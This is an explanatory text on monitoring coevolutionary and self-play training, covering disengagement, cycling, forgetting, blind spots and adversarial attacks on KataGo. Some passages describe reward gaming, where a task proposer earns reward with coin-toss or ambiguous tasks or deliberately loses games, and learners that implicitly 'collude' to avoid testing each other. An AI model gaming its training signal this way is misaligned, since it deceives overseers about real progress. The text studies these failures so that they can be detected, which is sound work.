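To prevent disengagement, Cartlidge and Bullock stopped rewarding parasites for winning as much as possible. They called this reduced virulence, after natural parasites such as the common cold, which spread better if they leave their hosts well enough to move around. In their first experiments, a parasite scored highest when its hosts won 25% of the time. With this scoring, every run with three-string parasites stayed engaged.

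Cartlidge's later formula gives a parasite the fitness

f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where x is its win rate divided by that of the best current parasite, and v, the virulence, is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − x/v)², so fitness peaks at x = v. With v = 0.75, a parasite at x = 0.75 gets a fitness of 1, while parasites at x = 0.5 and x = 1 both get 0.89. If the best parasite wins 80% of its contests, the formula therefore gives the highest fitness to one that wins 60%. With v = 1, the ranking is the same as under ordinary selection.

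At v = 0.75, typical runs stayed engaged under both mutation biases, but lower virulence makes improvement slower or incomplete. To measure this effect, Cartlidge had the members of a single population compete with each other, so that they could not disengage. After 600 generations, the average number was 99.1 with v = 1, 94.8 with v = 0.75 and 75.1 with v = 0.5. The best setting is the highest virulence that still keeps the sides engaged, but nobody knows that value in advance.

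A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation, adjusts v during the run. It lowers v when the average relative score of the parasites is above a target of 0.56 and raises it when the average is below. At the usual settings, v would fall by only about 0.0025 per generation if the average stayed at 0.76, so the method adjusts v faster in the first few generations.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, proposed a method with nothing to tune. Whenever δ rises, it calculates

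κ = n × δ^(1/δ), rounded up,

where n is the population size. On the stronger side, the κ worst members replace the κ best. On the weaker side, the κ best replace the κ worst. The method then lowers all scores on the stronger side by δ and raises those on the weaker side by δ, within the limits of 0 and 1. With 25 members, it substitutes one at δ = 0.3 and seven at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, κ is 19, but the best 19 and the worst 19 overlap, so in effect only six change.

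In a follow-up, *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022) compared the three methods in the numbers game across 55 combinations of mutation biases, with 100 runs for each.

| Method | Combinations where all runs stayed engaged | Combinations where all runs found a perfect host |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced virulence | 11 | 18 |
| Autonomous virulence adaptation | 22 | 16 |
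| Substitution of the fittest | 35 | 17 |

Substitution was much better at keeping the populations engaged but no better at finding perfect hosts. An overseer should therefore not report engagement as progress, even though progress requires it.

They also tried the methods on a program that recommends meals and exercise. One population started from the user's preferences and the other from random suggestions, which gave the first a large advantage. Reduced virulence, with v = 0.75, was little better than no remedy at preventing disengagement. The adaptive method kept the populations engaged most reliably, but substitution produced the best recommendations. With populations of 260 or more members, there was little disengagement even without a remedy.

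Substitution deletes the best members of the stronger side. In some runs, it repeatedly wiped out parasite lineages that were far ahead of the rest. Such an outlier could be the best result the run has found, so the overseer should save a copy before the method removes it.

None of these methods can re-engage populations that have fully disengaged. If every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and the virulence formula gives them all the same fitness. If δ is 1, κ equals the whole population and substitution changes nothing. Cartlidge confirmed this for reduced virulence with 30 runs started from a disengaged state, in which the time to re-engage did not depend on v, although a lower v should make the populations less likely to separate again. An overseer who finds full disengagement should replace the stronger side with an earlier saved copy, or add opponents of intermediate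 strength.

### Rewarding unusual wins

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew took a different approach in the 1990s with competitive fitness sharing. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the learners that beat it, so if N_j learners beat opponent j, each receives 1/N_j. In a population of ten, a learner that beats five opponents everyone else also beats earns 0.5. A learner whose only win is against an opponent nobody else beats earns 1.

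This keeps unusual abilities in the population, which makes it less likely that all learners will fail the same tests. But it also favours specialists, and a learner with one rare skill may do badly overall. It doesn't slow down a side that is pulling ahead, either. In the numbers game, a larger number beats everything a smaller one beats, so if both face the same opponents, the larger one never scores lower. The method also has no points to share when no learner wins.

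Rosin and Belew's shared sampling applies the same idea to choosing opponents. It builds a small, varied test sample by favouring opponents that can beat learners no one else in the sample can. This gets more information from a limited number of contests, but it relies on results from the previous generation, which may be out of date or, after disengagement, all identical.

### Regret and learnability

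A proposer that earns reward only for defeating the solver does best by setting impossible tasks. One way to prevent this is to require that another learner can solve them. Cartlidge describes an early version from 1998, Ficici and Pollack's "friendly competitor". They evolved tests against two populations of learners, and a test scored well if it was easy for the friendly population and hard for the hostile one.

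PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. One model designs environments, such as mazes, for two agents. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret, calculated as the second agent's score minus the first's. An impossible maze earns 0 − 0 = 0 and a trivial one earns 1 − 1 = 0. If the second agent solves a maze 80% of the time and the first agent solves it 20% of the time, the designer earns 0.6. The reward therefore favors solvable mazes that the first agent has not yet learned to solve.

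PAIRED requires training an extra agent, and its regret estimate depends on how well that agent performs. If both agents fail at a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero. Several later methods drop the extra agent and estimate regret from the learner's own results. They replay the environments with the highest estimates, and one of these methods, ACCEL, also makes small edits to those environments.

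These estimates can also be wrong. Alexander Rutherford and colleagues reported in *No Regrets* (2024) that common ones did not identify the environments an agent could learn most from, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. They got better results by choosing levels with high learnability, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The same variance determines whether a GRPO group is informative. Estimating it requires repeated attempts at each level, and the estimates must be updated as the learner improves.

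### Difficulty windows in R-Zero and J-Zero

R-Zero, a system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, rewards its proposer for tasks of medium difficulty. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If q is the share of answers that match it, the main part of the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|q − ½|.

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.2 when 90% agree and 0 when all agree. R-Zero then trains the solver only on questions where agreement falls in a middle band.

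J-Zero separates rewarding the proposer from selecting the training tasks. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average Judge score, minus a penalty for near-duplicate tasks, with a floor of zero, so it is higher when the solver does worse. Badly formatted tasks get a negative reward. A separate filter then has the solver answer a large pool of candidate tasks several times and keeps the tasks with the widest spread of scores. This removes most tasks on which every answer is equally bad. But the filter keeps a fixed number of tasks, even if the spread is small on all of them, so the overseer should log the spread itself as well as check that the training pool is full.

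Chu and colleagues report that R-Zero peaked in the second round of training and then declined, whereas J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds. They attribute much of the difference to retraining the Judge in every round on pairs of answers, one of which is expected to be better because of how the system produced it. With the Judge frozen, final scores were 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Retraining is also risky, because the answer assumed to be better may not be. For one of the two kinds of pair, an outside model preferred the supposedly better answer only 21% of the time in the first round, though this later rose to 70–80%. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how a much larger system would behave.

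### How medium difficulty can be gamed

A solver with a solve rate near 50% may be on the verge of learning something, or it may be guessing. If the proposer asks for the result of a coin toss that the question does not determine, the solver is right half the time, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum and almost no group of 16 counts as uninformative. Every measure of engagement looks excellent even though there is nothing to learn.

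R-Zero's reward is especially vulnerable to this because q measures agreement, not accuracy. An ambiguous question with two equally plausible answers earns the full reward. J-Zero's filter has a similar weakness, since an erratic Judge can give a task a wide spread of scores. Rewards of this kind also depend on the solver's randomness. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer earned almost no reward once the solver had become nearly deterministic.

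Reduced virulence has the same gap. In a game more complex than comparing numbers, a parasite could reach the ideal win rate by deliberately losing a random quarter of its games, and it would earn full fitness without showing which hosts were better. Cartlidge considered rewarding parasites directly for the spread in their hosts' scores, but preferred reduced virulence because it usually takes less computation and is easier to tune.

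A useful task is one that better solvers get right more often. To test for this, the overseer can give a sample of medium-difficulty tasks to several saved copies of the solver whose strength on the outside reference set is already known, and to a stronger outside model if one is available. If the solve rate rises with strength, the tasks measure real differences in ability. If it stays near 50% for every solver, success is probably a matter of chance, and the proposer has probably learned to produce tasks with random outcomes instead of difficult ones.

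## Checking for cycling and forgetting

Two populations can stay engaged, with plenty of variation in their scores, and still make no overall progress because they keep returning to strategies they abandoned earlier. The training scores look fine because each new learner beats its current opponents, so the overseer has to test learners against old opponents to detect the cycling.

### How circular games produce cycling

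In rock–paper–scissors, the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. But if one population plays paper a little too often, the other gains by playing more scissors. The first then gains by playing more rock, and so on. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 players, each player a set of three probabilities, one per move. At generation 120 of a typical run, the best player in population B always played paper. Within five generations, scissors had taken over in population A. B switched to rock, and by generation 140 A's best player chose paper 90% of the time. B then switched to scissors and A to rock, and around generation 165 B was back at paper, even though each switch had been an improvement against the current opponents.

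Less artificial tasks can have the same structure. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found that their simulated predators alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come close, while the prey alternated between staying still near a wall and driving around fast. Chasing works against still prey, but fast prey outrun a chaser. Fast prey tend to run into a predator that waits, but a waiting predator doesn't catch prey that stay still. In the best of ten runs, the prey discovered fast driving at generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

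Training doesn't always cycle when the game is circular, as the intransitive version of the numbers game shows. Each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in the dimension where the two players are closer. So (2, 1) beats (0, 0) and (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), both on the second number, while (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) on the first. A learner could cycle through these three players forever, beating the previous one at every step.

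Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, prove that a very simple learner makes progress anyway. It tries a small random change and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. Half of the changes it keeps raise both numbers, and the other half raise one number but lower the other by more. These losses are too small to cancel the gains from the first half. If all changes within a distance of 1 are equally likely, each accepted change raises both numbers by about 0.12 on average, so the chance that an early version can beat the current one shrinks towards zero.

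The same learner wanders aimlessly in a perfectly balanced circular game, but in a deceptive one it steadily gets worse, until early versions almost always beat it. The overseer therefore has to check whether this particular run is cycling, not just whether the game contains cycles.

### Regular cycles, irregular cycles and forgetting

Cartlidge and Bullock say that a system cycles if it repeatedly enters similar states in a similar order. A regular cycle takes the same time on each round, and an irregular one does not. Cycling involves repeated forgetting, but a learner can also forget how to beat an old opponent and never relearn it. Suppose a proposer stops writing geometry problems and the solver gets worse at geometry while it improves at algebra. This is forgetting without cycling, and putting some geometry back into the training pool may be enough to fix it.

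Irregular cycles are probably much more common than regular ones, because useful innovations turn up at irregular intervals in most realistic problems. In a second experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock replaced the three probabilities with small decision programs that chose each move in response to the opponent's last one. Mutation now rarely produced the right counter-strategy, so the wait for one varied. The best player in one population kept playing rock against paper from generation 23 until generation 37, when scissors appeared. The populations were disengaged during that time, so a run can show both disengagement and cycling.

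In the third experiment, parents were chosen at random, so there was no selection. Old strategies still reappeared from time to time, but in no particular order. This is random drift, in which a run has no useful selection. It calls for a different response from cycling, where selection works but the opponents are wrong.

### Playing saved copies against each other

The basic test is to save frozen copies of the learners throughout training and have them all play each other. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced an early version in 1995, the "current individual versus ancestral opponent" or CIAO plot. The best member of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and each result becomes a shaded cell in a triangular grid. The shading is smooth when progress is steady, because learners beat older opponents by wider margins, while regular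 cycling produces diagonal bands.

These invented figures show how the newest learner, from generation 100, might do against opponents from six points in a run. The cycle in the second row takes 60 generations.

| Pattern | Gen. 0 | Gen. 20 | Gen. 40 | Gen. 60 | Gen. 80 | Gen. 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| Regular cycling | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
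| Forgetting | 25% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 65% | 50% |

Real plots are rarely this clear. Cartlidge and Bullock got bands from the players with three probabilities. The decision programs were also cycling, but their plots showed an irregular patchwork of rectangles, which Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan. Of the 22 plots they found in the literature, 10 were tartan, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and none were banded. Some researchers had read tartan plots as evidence of cycling, but random drift also produced tartan, so the plots alone can't establish cycling.

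Their solution is to also record what the learners do. They marked every generation in which A's best player mostly played paper or B's best player mostly played rock. In the cycling run, rock in B was always followed by paper in A, but under drift there was no such sequence. An overseer can do the same with any strategies that are easy to recognise. Nolfi and Floreano used average speed and average distance from the opponent. For a language model, the record might cover the kinds of task the proposer writes and the methods the solver uses.

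Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament extends the CIAO plot to a full square by also playing each champion against opponents from later generations. A run of 500 generations requires 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon cut this to about 2,500 by using only every tenth generation. They looked in the resulting grid for breakdowns, where a champion loses to an opponent that its ancestor beat. Some breakdowns are brief, while others are permanent.

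They also compared whole columns, since champions with the same wins and losses probably play similarly. In one run, nearly all of one population's champions after generation 120 had similar columns. The exceptions, from around generations 310 and 460, were the only ones that could beat the opponents from generations 410 to 430. Comparing columns also helps detect cycling. If the newest learner's column resembles that of a learner from 200 generations ago more than those of its recent ancestors, an old strategy has probably returned.

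Sampling every tenth generation can hide a fast cycle. Likewise, if a cycle takes 40 generations and the overseer saves a copy every 40, all the copies look alike. Saving copies at irregular intervals avoids this problem.

Champions can also be unrepresentative of their populations. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack point out that results from champions depend on how one defines the best member and reveal little about the other members. They instead average the results of every member against every opponent, then compare the newest saved population with the oldest, using all the saved opponents. In simple games, this let them tell progress, disengagement, cycling and forgetting apart. The method takes a lot of computation, though. With 100 generations and 25 members on each side, the full table requires 6.25 million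 contests, or 62,500 if it includes only every tenth generation.

For a language model that invents its own tasks, the equivalent table has a row for each saved version of the solver and a column for each batch of tasks the proposer has written. If accuracy on an old batch falls from one version to the next, the solver has forgotten something. The answers to the old tasks need to be checked, because otherwise a falling score might only mean that the solver no longer makes the mistakes it made when it produced those answers.

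### Splitting the results into a ranking and a cyclic part

With 20 saved copies, an all-against-all table has 190 pairings, and it is hard to judge by eye how circular the results are. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe an exact way to measure this. It starts by converting win rates to log-odds. If i beats j with probability p_ij, then

A_ij = ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)).

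This is 0 for a win rate of 50%, 1 for about 73% and 2 for about 88%. Each copy's rating r_i is the average of its row, including a 0 for playing itself. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain:

C_ij = A_ij − (r_i − r_j).

Suppose checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 by 2, checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2 by 2, and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 by only 1. The ratings are

- r₁ = (0 − 2 − 1) / 3 = −1
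- r₂ = (2 + 0 − 2) / 3 = 0
- r₃ = (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.

| Pair | Actual lead | Lead predicted by ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 over 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 over 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The remainder is a small game of rock–paper–scissors, in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, all by the same margin. The overseer can measure its size by squaring the numbers in each column and adding them up. The sum is 9 for the actual leads, 6 for the part explained by the ratings and 3 for the cyclic part, so a third of the variation in these results is cyclic.

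Checkpoint 3 beats both of the others, so there is no circle here. The remainder only shows that checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 by less than expected, given its advantage over checkpoint 2. This may be an early sign that the learner is forgetting how to beat an old strategy. If checkpoint 1 beat checkpoint 3 by 1 instead, there would be a circle, and the cyclic share would be 93%.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a related warning that two similar methods can find cyclic components in a game with no circles. The overseer should therefore also count the triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only reliable wins should count, because if all the copies are equally good and each result is a coin toss, a quarter of all triples will form circles by chance. Chance also affects the remainder of 1 in the example above, which would have a standard error of about 0.16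 with 100 contests per pair, but about 0.5 with 10.

A rating curve can't replace the full table of results. An Elo rating, the kind used in chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a run cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each saved copy plays only the one before it, every copy wins and the ratings keep rising even though the strategies repeat. Even with a full table, a single number can mislead. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites work in which different rating systems gave vastly different results on the same table because it contained cycles.

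Strong programs can form such circles. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program called Zen. One AlphaGo version beat the other in 70% of games, the loser beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the winner in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. (A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so in practice one adds something like half a win to each side before converting.)

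For solvers and tasks, the same paper subtracts each solver's average skill and each task's average difficulty from the scores. If a solver does much worse on an old batch of tasks than its skill and the batch's difficulty suggest, that batch is a good place to look for forgetting.

### Which games have the most cycles

In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in which two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. Ordinary self-play does not account for the cyclic part, because it trains each learner only to beat the previous one.

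They also point out that a learner that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a circle whose members haven't all been found. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that rock was useless. A table of saved copies can therefore reveal circles among the strategies a run has found, but it can't rule out circles that include strategies the run hasn't found.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everybody, and wide in the middle because there are a huge number of ways to be mediocre.

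Their case includes a proof that very long cycles exist. In the proof, players use their opening moves to signal an identification number, then look up in a shared table who is supposed to win and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Go leaves enough room for signalling to allow a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into such cycles.

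To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues ran search programs of different strengths to sample about 1,000 players for most of the nine real games they studied. The tables of results had the predicted shape. They then simulated training with a population of fixed size, repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest available player that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but large enough ones reached the strongest players in almost every case. No population was large enough in a purely cyclic game, while a purely transitive game needed only a single player.

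If a training task has this shape, some cycling at middling skill is normal, and the cyclic share should shrink as the learners improve. A cyclic share that keeps growing is more worrying. Starting from a strong model should also help, because it skips the widest part of the top. But nobody has shown that tasks invented by language models have this shape. Some games don't, such as Colonel Blotto, where players divide a limited force among several battlefields and the number of strategies a player needs to mix keeps growing with skill.

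### Training against the past

The usual remedy for cycling is to keep old opponents in training. In the 1990s, Rosin and Belew proposed the hall of fame, which stores the best individual from every generation. Current learners play against a sample of these individuals, so a strategy that works only against the latest opponents spreads less easily.

Nolfi and Floreano tested a hall of fame with their robots. In the ordinary condition, each robot played the champions of the ten previous generations. In the hall-of-fame condition, it played ten champions drawn at random from all previous generations. Averaged over ten ordinary runs, performance in the master tournament did not rise. With the hall of fame, it rose throughout, because the robots kept refining a strategy instead of switching to another.

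Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, is older still. Each player chooses the best response to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. If the opponent has played rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times, the best response is paper, which would have won 50 of those rounds and lost 20. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, even though its latest choice may keep cycling. Fictitious self-play applies this method by training models to do well against a mixture of their opponents' past versions. An overseer of such a run may need to keep a mixture of saved copies, since the latest copy can still be easy to beat.

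Fictitious play can be slow when there are many strategies. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, compared it with other methods on versions of rock–paper–scissors, all with a limited number of evaluations. Fictitious play stayed almost exactly at the equilibrium with three strategies, but with 100 or 1,000 it ended much further away than any other method, despite starting at the equilibrium. Shi and colleagues propose scoring learners partly against current opponents and partly against one "marker" individual, which changes only when the learners meet set conditions. This method came closest to the equilibrium with 100 strategies, but policy space response oracles (PSRO) came closer with 1,000.

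PSRO computes an equilibrium mixture of the saved learners and trains a new learner against it. In Colonel Blotto, Balduzzi and colleagues found that PSRO did much better than self-play, but only about as well as training against all the saved learners equally. Their own variant, which encourages learners to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, did better than both.

The best-known large system of this kind is the league used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II, which reached the top "grandmaster" level in 2019. Czarnecki and colleagues write that agents in the league trained against a selection of past agents. The league also contained exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the other agents. Exploiters can introduce strategies that the main agents would not have found by playing their own past versions.

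### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the amount of history affects programs written by a language model. It used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each is written to make the others crash while it keeps running. Because the memory holds both code and data, warriors can overwrite each other's instructions and their own.

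Each run starts with one warrior. In every round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modifies existing warriors to find a new one that does well against its predecessors. The best one joins the list of opponents and stays unchanged in later rounds. To keep the search varied, the method sorts each round's warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each cell. The search did noticeably worse without the grid.

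Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28% of them. Most had specialised in defeating the one opponent they had trained against.

The researchers then did 96 longer runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They varied the history length K, the number of previous champions that each new warrior had to face. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied with, without having trained against them. Generality rose over the rounds at every history length. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4%.

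Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, even though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs, but it is one more reason not to take all the test opponents from separate runs of the same system.

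Cycling was measured by counting circular triples among the champions. There were 77% fewer with K = 10, the full history, than with K = 1, which is good evidence that old opponents reduce cycling. But generality rose even with K = 1, where circles were common, so a run can contain many circles and still improve, as the simple learner did in the numbers game. The K = 1 runs also had some memory, because every round started its search from all the previous champions. Old strategies therefore remained available even when they were no longer used as opponents.

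### When an archive makes champions worse

Despite these benefits, Nolfi and Floreano's hall-of-fame robots lost to ordinary ones in some conditions. Their results suggest when to expect this. In their first experiments, the prey could sense predators only at short range and had rear blind spots. The prey couldn't improve much on any one strategy, so they kept switching between strategies. The ordinary runs cycled, and using a hall of fame produced somewhat more general champions.

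The prey then received a camera with a wide field of view, which let them respond to better predators by refining what they already did. Both sides improved over the generations without a hall of fame, and the champions of the ordinary runs tended to beat those of the hall-of-fame runs. There were exceptions. For example, hall-of-fame predators caught ordinary prey more often than they caught hall-of-fame prey. Results also varied a lot among the ten runs in each condition.

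A likely reason is that each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the archive as it grows. By generation 100, a sample of ten from the whole archive has only about a 10% chance of including the newest champion. The ordinary runs also had a short memory, because they always included the ten latest champions. The experiment therefore compares using recent opponents with using a small sample of all opponents.

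An archive is therefore worth using when a run is cycling or forgetting, but it may hold back a run that is already improving. The overseer can find out which applies by running the all-against-all test before changing the training opponents. If the run needs an archive, reserving some places for recent opponents limits the dilution. For example, five of ten places could go to the latest champions and five to the rest of the archive, though the robot experiments didn't try this. Simione and Nolfi's generalist algorithm avoids the problem by using no archive.

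Using old opponents only for testing has none of these drawbacks, so the overseer should save them even if they never return to training. If a language model has forgotten something, the overseer should start by returning the batches on which its accuracy has dropped most to the training pool. Those batches then no longer provide an independent test, so the overseer should hold back some tasks of the same kind to check whether the solver has recovered the skill or only memorised the answers.

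## Checking for mediocre stable states and blind spots

A run can keep both sides engaged, show no cycling, and still settle into a mediocre stable state, where both sides play badly and neither gains by changing alone. A blind spot is a narrower failure, in which learners that may be very strong overall handle some kind of position or task badly because training rarely presents it. In both cases the learners test only each other, so scores from within the run don't reveal the problem.

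### How learners come to spare each other

In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack explain mediocre stable states with what they call the meta-game of learning. The learners play an ordinary game, such as chess, while the meta-game determines which strategies survive training. A strategy can survive because it is good or because play never reaches the positions where it is bad.

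Suppose two learners, A and B, are competent in one familiar kind of position and weak everywhere else. Each can stay with familiar positions or steer play into unfamiliar ones, which exposes the other's weaknesses but also its own. These invented figures show the chance that each learner's current strategy survives the next round of selection, with A's chance first.

| | B stays with the familiar | B explores |
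|---|---|---|
| A stays with the familiar | 90%, 90% | 20%, 60% |
| A explores | 60%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

If B stays with the familiar, A's strategy survives 90% of the time by doing the same and only 60% of the time by exploring. The same is true for B, so neither gains by changing alone. Mutual exploration would also be stable, since a strategy facing an explorer survives 50% of the time by exploring and only 20% by staying with the familiar. It would probably also produce much better players. But both strategies are more likely to survive when neither tests the other, even though one side's win is still the other's loss in every game.

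Blair and Pollack call this collusion, although the learners don't intend it. It comes from a feedback loop. If A keeps steering play into one kind of position, B benefits from getting good at it. That should drive A elsewhere, since A now faces a stronger opponent there. But if B can also influence where play goes, its new skill means it benefits from steering the same way, which makes A's skill there more valuable again. The two can then spend a whole run in a small part of the game. They can also collude by drawing every game or by taking turns to give away easy wins. An overseer can check the game records for a growing share of draws, a shrinking variety of positions, or results that depend only on who moves first.

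### Why backgammon escaped

TD-Gammon's success at backgammon at first seemed due to its learning algorithm. Pollack and Blair tested this by replacing the algorithm with a much cruder one. They started with a small neural network whose weights were all zero, changed them randomly, and played the changed version against the original. If the challenger won more than half the games, it became the new champion.

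The networks improved quickly and then became mediocre, because a weak challenger could replace a good champion by luck. Pollack and Blair therefore had the two networks play each set of dice rolls twice, swapping who went first. They also moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger's, and raised the wins a challenger needed from three out of four to seven out of eight. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong program trained on human experts' preferences.

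Because such a simple method worked, Blair and Pollack give much of the credit to backgammon itself. The game has no draws, and its dice vary the positions and make it hard to give away a win reliably. While the two sides' pieces could still block and hit each other, the network's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so it could learn something from almost every position. They present this as a conjecture and warn that adding randomness to another game helps only if it removes opportunities for collusion.

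A rising rate of successful challengers gives overseers poor evidence of progress. Pollack and Blair saw challengers succeed more often as the champion got better, because small changes to a good network mostly left its play the same, so a match of four games was close to a coin toss. Before they made the test stricter, the champion had begun to drift and was doing worse against PUBEVAL.

### Improving on too few things

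Overspecialisation, or focusing, can produce a blind spot even when learners compete hard. This can happen in the version of the numbers game where the dimension with the largest difference decides the contest. Suppose all the current opponents differ only in their first number.

| Player | Against (10, 6, 6) | Against (12, 6, 6) | Against (14, 6, 6) | Against an outsider, (10, 12, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
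| Balanced: (10, 9, 9) | Win | Win | Loss | Win |
| Lopsided: (17, 4, 4) | Win | Win | Win | Loss |

Selection favours the lopsided player, although its numbers add up to 25 and the balanced player's to 28. A descendant with (18, 3, 3) would still beat all three current opponents, so the neglected abilities can keep falling without causing any losses. If the lopsided player's ancestors also competed on the first number, it beats them too, and testing all saved copies against each other would appear to show steady progress.

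In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) compared focusing with intransitivity, or circular results, in experiments on the numbers game. Contrary to expectations, focusing could harm coevolution more than intransitivity did, even in games with no circles. An overseer who finds no circles therefore hasn't ruled out focusing. They also proved that a large class of coevolution problems has the same structure as a numbers game with several dimensions. This makes the finding relevant beyond the numbers game, though it doesn't show how often focusing does serious harm in practice.

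### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

The clearest evidence of a blind spot in a very strong learner comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. In their method, victim-play, the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It can query KataGo's neural network to predict replies but can't see the network's weights. Because the adversary starts from random weights, it needs easy opponents first. It begins against an early version of KataGo that does no search, then plays later versions, and finally plays versions that examine more and more positions before each move.

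The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This is known as the cyclic attack, but it is unrelated to cycling in training. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

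The ring adversary won every game against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo beats human professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary. This circle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of games, in which such circles should become rare among the strongest players.

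One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Others have used the same attack to beat several more Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two new ones by training new adversaries against each. The first new defence alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information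 from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
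| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks on the defended systems did take more computation and succeed less often. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the second row fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. But none of the defences removed the weakness. Human players saw only minor differences between the new attacks and the old ones, and could handle all of them easily.

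An adversary trained from an early, less specialised version of the ring attack exposed a second weakness in KataGo. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped it from capturing back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions, but did less well against deeper search.

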